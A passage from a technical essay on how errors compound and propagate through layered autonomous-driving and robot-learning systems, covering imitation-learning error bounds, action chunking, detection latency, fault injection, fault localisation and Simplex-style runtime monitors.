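But the amounts are the same only if the model is exact. If a car's brakes are 10 percent stronger than the model assumes, every braking command adds to the estimation error, and the worse estimate then affects the next command. A regulator that receives the exact state is guaranteed to stay stable even if its commands have half or twice the intended effect, or lag by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of an oscillation). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that a regulator working from a Kalman filter's estimate has no guaranteed margins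 for such mismatches.

The proof is an example with two state variables. If g is the gain of the regulator and h the gain of the filter, the loop is stable only while the actual strength of the actuator, divided by the assumed strength, stays below

1 + 1/(g h)

For one ordinary choice of weights, both optimal gains are about 4.24 and the limit is 1.056, so an actuator 6 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Higher gains bring the limit closer to 1.

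Many controllers of this kind have comfortable margins, and an engineer can calculate the margin for any particular controller, but Doyle showed that it can't be inferred from the quality of the parts. Layered AI agents are further from safety on this point than Doyle's example, because their surroundings aren't linear and errors such as missing a pedestrian aren't Gaussian noise. They lack even the guarantee that designing the parts separately is optimal when the model is right.

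### How a small error rate becomes a large one

Many agents learn to act by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Its training data contain the situations the expert encountered. Once the network makes a mistake, it may face situations the expert never encountered, where its error rate can be much higher.

Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, took it as the starting point for a remedy. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the network errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong too, which costs T − t + 1. Adding this up over all steps gives

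ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, the expected number of mistakes is about 5. It would be 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

Some problems are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous answer, so one wrong answer leads to more. Their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same 100 steps and 0.1 percent error rate. But a car that drifts 10 centimetres usually still has a familiar view of the road, so its error rate may hardly change.

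The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first demonstrates the task, and the network learns from the recordings. Then the network acts, at least part of the time, and the expert labels each situation the network reaches with the correct action. The network trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the training data cover the situations that the network's mistakes lead to.

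The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most about

u T ε

plus a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best available policy on the situations collected during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small number and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 3, the example above gives 0.3 mistakes plus the constant.

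This guarantee requires an expert who is available for many rounds (roughly in proportion to u × T), a single policy that does well on all the situations collected, and a training loss with a suitable mathematical form. Most importantly, the expert must be able to recover from mistakes, which is possible when a car drifts but not when a glass breaks. When one mistake spoils the rest of the task, u is about as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case even for a learner that can query the expert.

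### Why steering is harder to copy than chess

The T² argument counts each action as right or wrong. That works for chess moves, but a network that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Its error rate is essentially 100 percent even if it is always within a hundredth of a degree, so the bound is useless here.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small continuous errors can be much worse than quadratic. They considered systems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both with and without the expert in control. Even so, there are tasks where any smooth policy that chooses one action at a time from the current state, and learns only from demonstrations, can have an error in use of at least about

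1.05^T × (error on the expert's data)

until the error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps the factor is 131, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000.

The construction resembles Doyle's problem. The demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The learner can't tell which system it has, so any corrections it copies may be the wrong ones. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing produced larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones in the end, because the system settled by itself.

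This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to avoid it, such as policies that commit to several actions at once or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system is unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two of these methods can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The first is action chunking, in which a policy outputs a series of actions and carries them out before it uses a new observation. It works if the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough. The second is to add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so the expert has to show how to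 recover from small deviations. This also works for systems that are unstable without control, and unlike DAgger, it doesn't need the expert to come back and label the network's mistakes.

### Do real errors shrink by themselves?

The guarantee for chunking assumes that the system absorbs small errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve simulated robot tasks. At thousands of moments in each task, Goyal changed one arm movement by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, ran the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the gap between the robot's new path and its original one.

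At the fitted rate, the deviation would at least halve over 24 steps at no more than 5.5 percent of these moments in any task, and at least double at 3 to 31 percent. Most of the rest changed too little to count as either. When Goyal fitted the rate to only the first eight steps, the share with a doubling rose to between 40 and 85 percent. Errors typically grew quickly and then levelled off, so ρ was above 1 at first and close to 1 later.

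Goyal then let the policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. Errors that had grown without replanning now often stayed roughly level, but they very rarely shrank. These policies had learned to imitate experts who seldom needed to recover, so their poor recovery isn't surprising. The experiment covers only single small errors and doesn't measure whether the robot still completed its task. A deviation that levels off at a centimetre may not matter when the robot opens a drawer, but it may cause the robot to fail when hanging a tool on a hook.

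If replanning doesn't shrink errors, a policy may lose little by replanning less often. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that it can even perform much better. On ten long simulated tasks, policies that chose each action from the latest image succeeded 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for policies that chose several actions at once.

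Chunking is usually said to help because it leaves the policy fewer decisions to get wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a policy that decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier, and it succeeded 86.8 percent of the time. They argue that an older observation helps because fewer of the robot's own errors have affected it, so it looks more like the training data. In their analysis, the error of a policy that uses the latest observation can grow as 2^T over T steps, while a chunk or delay of k steps limits the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, the growth factor is about a million with the latest observation and about 121 with k = 10.

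Past observations also help a policy handle human habits in its training demonstrations. In one set of demonstrations, people paused for several time steps after reaching a drawer handle. The current image doesn't show how long the robot has been waiting, so a policy without memory can't use the length of the pause to decide when to move.

Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunks. On a difficult tool-hanging task, success was 28.0 percent with the latest observation, 51.6 percent with the best fixed delay and 75.2 percent with chunks. Picking a random delay for each step raised success to 71.8 percent, which suggests that the chunked policy also benefits from combining several slightly different predictions.

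Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) emphasize memory much more in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. When they replaced the demonstrations with those of an automated expert that responded only to the current state, policies did best when they took a new observation at every step. So did policies that learned from ordinary demonstrations but received a long enough history of images. Measures against compounding errors had a much smaller effect.

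The disagreement may come partly from how much data each group used. Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 demonstrations per task, while Lazzati and colleagues used 50 in their main tests, and a policy trained on less data makes larger errors that can compound. If so, long chunks partly substitute for data and memory. They also keep a robot from responding mid-chunk if someone moves the cup, a drawback that static tasks don't test.

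### The arithmetic of retries

Long tasks also fail in larger units, such as a missed grip or a click on the wrong button. Suppose a task has 20 subgoals and an agent completes each with probability p = 0.95. It completes them all with probability 0.95^20, or 36 percent. If the agent notices a share q of its failures and retries once each time, the chance of completing a subgoal becomes

p + (1 − p) × q × p

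| Failures noticed and retried once | Success per subgoal | Success over 20 subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Nine in ten | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

Noticing failures matters more here than retrying many times. If the agent misses half of its failures, allowing unlimited retries instead of one raises the total only from 58.7 to 59.5 percent, because the agent never retries after a failure it misses.

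The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent notices every failure, but half of the failures have a cause that would make every retry fail too, such as a box with no room for the gripper, success is again about 59 percent. The calculation also assumes that the agent never mistakes a success for a failure, has time for the retries, and does no lasting damage when it fails. A robot that knocks a bottle over while reaching for it no longer has a 95 percent chance of success on the next attempt.

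### Continuing from a corrupted state

A failed action can leave the scene different from what the next step requires, so a robot that carries on may fail again. In *HELM*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA, a model that turns images and an instruction into arm movements, on 200 simulated episodes with five or six subgoals each. In 26 percent of the 83 episodes that failed, the robot continued after a failed action and failed again within ten steps. In 41 percent, it acted as if a completed subgoal were still open. One robot tried at step 52 to put away a mug that it had already put away at step 12. The model received only eight steps of history, which no longer included step 12.

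The researchers also disturbed the scene between two subgoals, without any signal to the robot. They moved an object by up to 5 centimetres in each direction or switched the gripper between open and closed. OpenVLA succeeded in 58.4 percent of normal runs and 12.3 percent of disturbed runs. Four times as much image history raised its success rate in disturbed runs only to 14.7 percent, so most of the drop wasn't due to a lack of recent images.

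HELM surrounds the same model with a memory of completed subgoals, a network that predicts whether an action will fail, and a recovery routine. The routine tries to return the robot to an earlier good state and then repeats the subgoal. With all three parts, the success rate after a disturbance was 54.2 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for a version that replanned from the disturbed state without going back.

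The difference favours rollback, but only where the agent can undo its actions. It can put a pen back in a drawer but can't take back a drug that a patient has received. The researchers consider the version without rollback the practical one for real robots. Even the full system did much worse after a disturbance, succeeding 58.4 percent of the time compared with 81.5 percent in normal runs. All the tests were in simulation. The results for individual tasks average 56.8 and 79.6 percent rather than the reported 58.4 and 81.5, so differences of a couple of points mean little, but the drop from 58.4 to 12.3 is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

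### Correct information that arrives too late

A scene model can also become wrong even if no layer makes a mistake, because the scene changes while the layers compute. If a car approaches at 15 metres per second and detection takes 0.128 seconds, the car is 1.9 metres closer by the time its position reaches the planner.

A known delay is fairly easy to correct. The system attaches a time to each measurement and moves the object forward along its path. What remains is the effect of any acceleration a during the delay τ:

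½ a τ²

For a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, this is 5 centimetres. The correction works less well if the planner assumes a fixed delay but the actual delay varies, or if the object is a pedestrian, who can turn around in one step.

Delay also affects stability, because a late correction can push in the wrong direction. For a swerve that repeats f times a second, a delay of τ seconds produces a lag of 360 × f × τ degrees. At one swerve per second, a delay of 0.128 seconds produces a lag of 46 degrees, which is most of the 60 degrees that Doyle's regulator can tolerate even with exact knowledge of the state.

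The figure of 0.128 seconds comes from *ADPerf* (2025), in which Pham, Costa and colleagues timed object detection in Apollo and Autoware, two widely used open-source driving systems. Lidar detection took an average of 116 milliseconds in Apollo and 128 in Autoware. Apollo's camera detection took only 8 milliseconds, but the step that combines the two waits for the lidar result.

When overloaded, both systems process the newest scan and discard any others that arrived in the meantime. The recordings used for Apollo contained 20 scans a second, and Apollo dropped 52.7 percent of them. At a more usual 10 scans a second, the average detection would still take longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans. Each additional object added about 0.8 milliseconds in Apollo, so the system is slowest on crowded streets, where a late detection is most likely to matter. In the earlier braking example,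 the car would hit the obstacle if all delays together exceeded 0.75 seconds.

Pham and colleagues then altered recorded scenes to slow the detectors. Adding vehicles slowed the detector that Autoware uses by an average of 11.5 milliseconds, and adding noise slowed Apollo's by up to 6.2 milliseconds. They fed the remaining detections to Trajectron++, the prediction network from the study of class uncertainty. Its forecasts moved by at most 0.24 metres on average and 0.34 metres at the end point. No scene lost more than two scans in a row, so the network could still estimate each vehicle's motion.

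The effect was much larger in a closed loop. In a simulator, Autoware had to drive 60 metres and change lanes, which it did in 30 seconds. After the researchers added four vehicles to the next lane, the share of scans that took longer than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8 to 23 percent. The car stopped and never changed lanes, although it could have done so safely.

They traced this to a chain of errors. Some vehicles went undetected for more than a second, so the tracker deleted them. When they reappeared, the tracker had no past positions for them, as with the woman in Tempe after each change of label, so the predictions were poor. Each time a vehicle turned up somewhere that didn't match its prediction, the car made a new plan. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the car froze once it began to replan constantly.

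The open-loop test on recorded scenes could not have revealed this. In the simulated test, however, the four vehicles both slowed the detector and made the lane change harder to plan, so either could have contributed to the failure. Slowing the detector by the same amount in the original scene would show how much of the failure came from delay alone.

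## Measuring how far an error travels and finding where it began

In fault injection, an engineer introduces a known fault, such as slowing Autoware's detector while leaving the scene unchanged, then follows it through the layers and records whether the car does anything dangerous. After a crash, investigators know what the car did and have to find the layer where the trouble began. Both procedures compare runs that differ in only one respect, so nearly all of this work takes place in simulators.

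### Choosing which faults to inject

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced DriveFI, a tool that corrupts data inside a driving system while the car drives through a simulated scene. They tried it on two complete systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. To measure danger they used the safety potential

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is positive, both forwards and sideways.

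In the earlier braking example, the car needed 18.75 metres to stop and had 30 metres of clear road, so δ was 11.25 metres. If a corrupted throttle command accelerates that car at 3 metres per second squared for 0.13 seconds, its speed rises by 0.4 metres per second and its stopping distance by about a metre. This does no harm when δ is 11.25 metres, but the same fault would make the car unsafe if δ were only half a metre.

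Jha and colleagues first injected faults at random, either flipping bits in the graphics processor or replacing a module's output with an arbitrary value. About 5,000 experiments took several weeks and produced no safety hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of the obstacle ahead or leaving the lane.

To target their search, the researchers built a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The links followed the flow of data through the driving system over three successive time steps, and the researchers trained the network on runs with and without random faults. They then recorded a fault-free drive and, for each moment in the recording, set one variable to a corrupted value. The network predicted the car's motion at the next step, and the new δ was calculated from the laws of braking. If δ had been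 positive and fell to zero or below, the tool marked the fault as critical.

Each scenario had 2,400 scenes (single camera frames) and 41 possible types of fault, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle. That makes 98,400 candidates per scenario, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. The search covered three scenarios in under four hours and selected 561 faults. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 proved hazardous. The hazardous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, mostly where a pedestrian had just entered the scene model, where the car was starting to brake, or in a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow.

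### Why most faults disappear

Driving systems mask isolated faults in several ways. They recompute everything many times a second (7.5 in these tests), so a good output soon replaces a single bad one. Sensor fusion can outvote a single faulty sensor. The targeted search never selected faults in the camera's own classification of an object, but faults in the class produced by fusion made up 15 percent of the critical faults. The controller also smooths sudden changes in its commands.

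The driving situation masks many faults, since an undetected obstacle matters little if the car wasn't going to reach it. One of the three scenarios had no other vehicle in the car's lane, and the search found no critical faults in that scenario.

Even a fault that reaches the wheels often leaves time for correction. When the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, the car sped up and then braked to compensate. In another run, the 30 corrupted frames came so late in the drive that the car had no room left to brake.

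Because so many errors are masked, random testing can make a system look safer than it is. If 5,000 independent trials produce no hazard, the hazard rate is below about 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence, but that rate is an average over moments when almost any fault would be harmless. Real errors don't occur at random moments. A detector is more likely to miss a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, which is also when a miss is most dangerous.

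The contrast between 0 and 460 hazards exaggerates the benefit of the targeted search. The three scenarios had 295,200 candidate faults, of which about one in 640 was a confirmed hazard, so 5,000 random draws from the same candidates should find about eight. The random experiments used a different mixture of faults, including 2,400 processor faults in NVIDIA's system, while the targeted faults all went into Apollo. Nobody simulated the full set of candidates, so the number of dangerous faults the search missed is also unknown.

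### Faults that stay

Recomputing doesn't help if every new frame contains the same error. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied lasting faults such as a cracked lens or a misaligned lidar. They used their tool, FADE, to inject 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault into Apollo. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and counted a violation only if the fault-free car drove safely. Violations included collisions, running red lights, blocking other road users and failing to arrive.

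| Fault | Violations in 100 scenarios, camera | Violations in 100 scenarios, lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Fusion masked a misaligned camera almost completely but hardly masked a misaligned lidar, because Apollo relies on the lidar for distances. One sensor therefore can't always make up for a fault in the other. For traffic lights, Apollo relies on the camera, because lidar can't detect their colour. When a camera fault tinted the image red, Apollo misread green lights as red and stopped. A yellow tint made it drive through yellow lights as if they were green.

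For each fault, FADE used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most harmful settings, to search for a version that would cause a violation. Because of this search, these counts aren't failure rates. Random settings produced fewer violations, in line with the DriveFI results.

They also repeated some of the simulated violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of road users. On average, 60 to 62 percent of the selected camera cases and 80 to 82 percent of the lidar cases happened again. The figure was 92 percent for strong light, which is a common-cause failure because it blinds both sensors at once.

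### From missed detections to hazards

An engineer can estimate how often an error gets all the way through by multiplying together the share of errors that survives each step. The numbers below are invented.

| Step | Share that continues | Cases left per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses an object | | 36 |
| The miss outlasts the tracker's memory | 5% | 1.8 |
| The object is in the car's path | 1% | 0.018 |
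| The last check before the brakes also misses it | 10% | 0.0018 |

This gives one hazard in about 556 hours. A car can therefore be in danger only rarely even if its detector misses an object every 100 seconds. But a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 18 hazards a day.

Every percentage has to be conditional on the steps before it. The 10 percent in the last row must be the check's miss rate for objects in the path that the detector has already missed for longer than the tracker can bridge. Suppose the check misses 10 percent of all objects but 60 percent of these, because it uses the same camera as the detector and glare affects both. The car then has a hazard every 93 hours, six times as often as you would calculate from the overall figure. Dependence between steps can also make hazards rarer if, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest, objects in dangerous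 positions are easier to detect.

The later percentages are hardest to measure because few cases get that far. In 1,000 hours of driving, the example gives 36,000 misses but only 18 cases that reach the last check. If the check fails in two of the 18, its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 35 percent.

Fault injection can supply the missing cases, for example by deleting an object in the car's path thousands of times. But if the engineer deletes it only from the object list, the camera image stays clear, and a check that uses the image will probably catch the error. A real miss often happens because the image is bad. Adding glare to the image instead of deleting the list entry preserves the link between the bad image and the miss.

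Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated how errors spread between stages of perception, such as from detecting an object to measuring its distance. In their model, the rate of errors at a stage is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ M ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where λ₀ is the rate of errors that begin at this stage and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier error one stage upstream. M is the average number of further errors that each upstream error triggers, and ω sets how quickly its influence fades. If M is 0.2, for instance, 36 detection errors an hour lead to about seven additional distance errors. If ω is 2 per second, half of those occur within 0.35 seconds.

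The researchers estimate λ₀ from simulations without upstream faults, then inject such faults to estimate M and ω. This procedure matters because the model uses only the times of errors, so in ordinary driving data, a burst of rain that disturbs both stages could make one stage's errors appear to cause the other's.

### Combining perception and policy failures

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to whole accidents. Its simulated car switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. Most of the switching rates come from data on human drivers. In a braking state, perception may overlook the hazard for a while, or the driving policy (planning together with its safety monitors) may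 respond wrongly to a hazard that perception has detected.

| What can fail | Chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours | Chance of a minor accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour of braking for hazards | 1.2% | about 2% |

When Popov and colleagues let both hazard detection and the driving policy fail, the accident rate depended almost entirely on how often the policy failed after a timely detection. Raising the policy's failure rate after a late detection by as much as a hundredfold made almost no difference, because such an accident can happen only if a hazard is first overlooked. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy.

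That conclusion depends heavily on parameters they had to assume. In their data, a car driving fast between intersections enters a braking state hundreds of times an hour, so a car that overlooks one hazard in 1,000 would miss a great many in 9,100 hours. The model converts these misses into an accident probability of only about 0.2 percent, so it must treat nearly all of them as harmless. If more of them led to crashes, perception would matter much more. The two rows of the table also start from different quantities, a probability per hazard and a rate per hour, and neither was measured for a real car.

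The comparison between places is more useful. With the same probability of overlooking a hazard, fast driving between intersections contributed more serious accidents than fast driving through them, but at low speed intersections contributed more accidents. A developer could use such results to decide where better detection would prevent the most harm, then measure the assumed values that affect the answer.

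### Replaying a crash with one layer corrected

Tracing a failure back to its source starts with asking whether the crash would still have happened if a given layer had been right. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) automated this check for Apollo in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, in effect applying oracle substitution to a single crash.

A simulator holds the position and future path of every object, so it can replace perception, prediction and localization (the estimate of the car's own position) with correct answers. It can also replace control by moving the car exactly along the planned path. No ideal planner exists, so the tool tests planning by correcting every other layer and running the scenario again. If the car still breaks a rule, the tool attributes the violation to planning. Otherwise, it corrects the other layers one at a time until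 one correction prevents the violation.

The tool then searches for the last perception output at which switching to perfect perception would still have prevented the crash. If switching three seconds before the crash prevents it but switching two seconds before does not, the tool keeps halving the interval between those times until it finds that output. For planning, it reports the first planned path that breaks a rule.

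It named the right component for all eight real bugs in the test and every fault the researchers injected. It took at most about 20 minutes per case, whereas an experienced researcher can need half a day or more. In one case, Wan and colleagues used the result to narrow 400,000 lines of code to 53, including the check that had made the car stop for two obstacles outside its lane.

The perfect score on real bugs is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the eight bugs were in planning and a tool that always blamed planning would have got those seven right. Elimination can also blame planning wrongly. If a pedestrian steps out too close for any car to stop, the collision still happens after every correction, so elimination attributes it to planning.

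Other tools change the scene or the settings instead of a layer's output. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated car that came to a complete stop in a roundabout. They removed nearby objects and found that the car drove on without a certain red truck. Comparing the messages between modules in the two runs shows which module deviated first. This narrows the search for the setting at fault, which helps because the driving software Apollo alone has more than 1,100 settings. Here, the network that looks for red lights gave the truck a braking probability of about 0.2, and the software braked for anything above 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop.

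A setting of 0.5 would have prevented this failure, but it isn't necessarily a good one, because a car that ignores a braking probability of 0.4 might run a real red light. Any proposed repair needs testing on the situations the old setting handled correctly.

A visible symptom can also make the wrong layer look faulty. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes an Apollo car that stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planner seemed too cautious, but a faulty filter in the prediction module had caused it to predict that the other vehicle would get in the way. *MoDitector* (2025) allows for such inherited errors when it scores individual modules. For example, it compares the car's actual movement with the planned movement, so accurately following a bad plan doesn't count as a control error.

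### When two layers share the blame

Wan and colleagues assume that each violation has one responsible component. They argue that if a car drives 18,000 miles between disengagements (moments when it hands over control), the probability of two independent causes coinciding on a given mile is about one in 18,000². This estimate holds for rare, independent events, but a dormant fault can be present on every mile until another layer's error activates it.

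They use the Tempe crash to motivate their tool. The crash illustrates the difficulty well, since either a correct forecast or a steady "pedestrian" label could probably have prevented it. The tool tries correcting perception first and stops when a correction works, so it would probably attribute the crash to perception and never test prediction. It would also find no fault in the planner, because the planner's one-second suppression of the brakes does no harm if the car never gets into an emergency.

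*DynNPC* (2024) reports a simulated side collision at an intersection in which the car mispredicted another vehicle's path and shook while turning. Its analysis found problems in both prediction and control. How an engineer should address two such errors depends on how they combine.

| | The crash needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only one | No crash | Crash |
| Correct both | No crash | No crash |
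| Apparent blame when testing one at a time | Each seems fully responsible | Each seems innocent |
| Shapley share | Half each | Half each |
| Smallest sufficient repair | Either one | Both |

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which studies software agents, uses the Shapley value to avoid double-counting. The method introduces the errors in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the chance of failure. If a failure requires two errors together, whichever is introduced second adds the whole effect, so each gets half on average. They also get half each if either error alone is enough, because whichever is introduced first then adds the whole effect.

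The Shapley value therefore divides blame consistently but can't show whether one repair would be enough. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a study of financial agents, instead looks for the smallest set of messages that would remove the loss if repaired together. This is more useful than a percentage of blame to an engineer deciding what to fix, but it takes more work to find because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional message.

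Joint causes may be common. In *AUDITA* (2026), 138 of 145 bad outcomes (95 percent) in teams of software agents involved both an agent that solved the problem and one that combined the answers. Methods that blamed a single agent had an average attribution error of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Shapley values. However, the study used injected faults and a definition of responsibility that depends on each agent's duties. If a combining agent has a duty to catch wrong answers, it will share the blame for most of those that get through. The 95 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for cars, but whether the checker shares the blame is also a question in cars whenever one layer is supposed to check another.

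### Can recorded drives predict the result?

Running whole routes in a closed-loop simulator can take hours for each model, so developers want to know how much they can learn from recorded drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car. In Bench2Drive, the car drives 220 short simulated routes among vehicles that react to it.

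NAVSIM's overall score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where "no collision" counts only collisions that are the car's fault. Eight driving systems had complete results on both benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the systems in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
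|---|---|
| Overall | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| On the road | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No collision | 0.45 |

The older open-loop measure, distance from the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop driving performance in a separate set of seven systems. Scoring a plan by what it would lead to evidently works better than scoring it by how closely it copies a person, much as planner-centred metrics work better than average detection scores.

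Eight systems are enough to show that the overall score is related to closed-loop driving, but not how strongly. A rough 95 percent interval for the overall score's correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. For the collision score, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data can't establish that collisions are a worse predictor of closed-loop driving than progress is. Leaving out one system, SafeDrive, raises the collision score's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67.

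The collision scores were also close together, with seven of the eight between 97.8 and 98.6 percent, so tiny differences decide the order. Closed-loop scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system, more than the gap between several neighbours in the ranking. Under these conditions, a low correlation means that the collision score no longer separates good systems from one another, not that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

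SafeDrive had the best collision score but came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation fits poorly, because the Bench2Drive rules used for this comparison report slow driving separately, and SafeDrive's progress score was the third highest of the eight. Wang and colleagues also suggest that small delays accumulate, as when a slightly slow car misses a green light and waits through the red. This is plausible, and although comparing final scores can't test it, a study could do so by injecting a small delay into one system and following it along a whole route.

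Part of the gap comes from the other vehicles. *AETHER* (2026) ran four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once among vehicles that followed their recorded paths and once among vehicles that reacted. In 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic reduced collisions that weren't the car's fault by 0.28 per run. Nearly all such collisions with replayed vehicles were rear-end crashes in which the replayed vehicle drove into the car, and the car had braked hard beforehand in only 6 percent of them. Collisions that were the car's fault rose by 0.04 per run, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Counting only at-fault collisions, as NAVSIM does, therefore removes most of the distortion that replayed traffic causes, although the interval doesn't rule out some crashes that occur only when other vehicles react.

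## Runtime checks and fallback maneuvers

Simulation can reveal many dangerous errors before a car goes into service, but some will still occur on the road. A runtime monitor checks another layer's output while the car drives and blocks any that looks unsafe. The car then needs a fallback maneuver, such as stopping or pulling over. But the monitor may miss the same pedestrian as the layer it checks, and the fallback maneuver may itself injure someone.

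### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, without adding, changing or deleting items, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however badly the fast program performs.

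A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. It combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can, and a switch chooses between them:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts which states the system could be in at the next check if it carries out the command.
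3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car approaches a stationary object at 15 metres per second. The simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, and the switch checks every 0.1 seconds. Braking takes 18.75 metres and the delays add 6, so the switch has to act while the object is at least 24.75 metres away. At 20 metres, the simple controller can no longer prevent a collision.

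Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions where the secondary controller can fly it stably.

A monitor that checks only the current state can trigger many fallbacks without improving results. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on simulated trips with a faulty planner that might, for example, drive safely but skip a required checkpoint. A monitor that checked only the current state triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the trip success rate was 44 percent, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that predicted how the trip would continue, and rejected commands that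 left no acceptable continuation, did consistently better.

Sha requires that faults in the capable controller can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs on time. In a car, the switch must also have accurate information about the current state. If the switch and both controllers use the same scene model and a pedestrian is missing from it, the switch approves the capable controller's command, and the simple controller wouldn't brake for the pedestrian either.

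### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For driving, the recoverable region depends on what other road users might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The simplest rule gives the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

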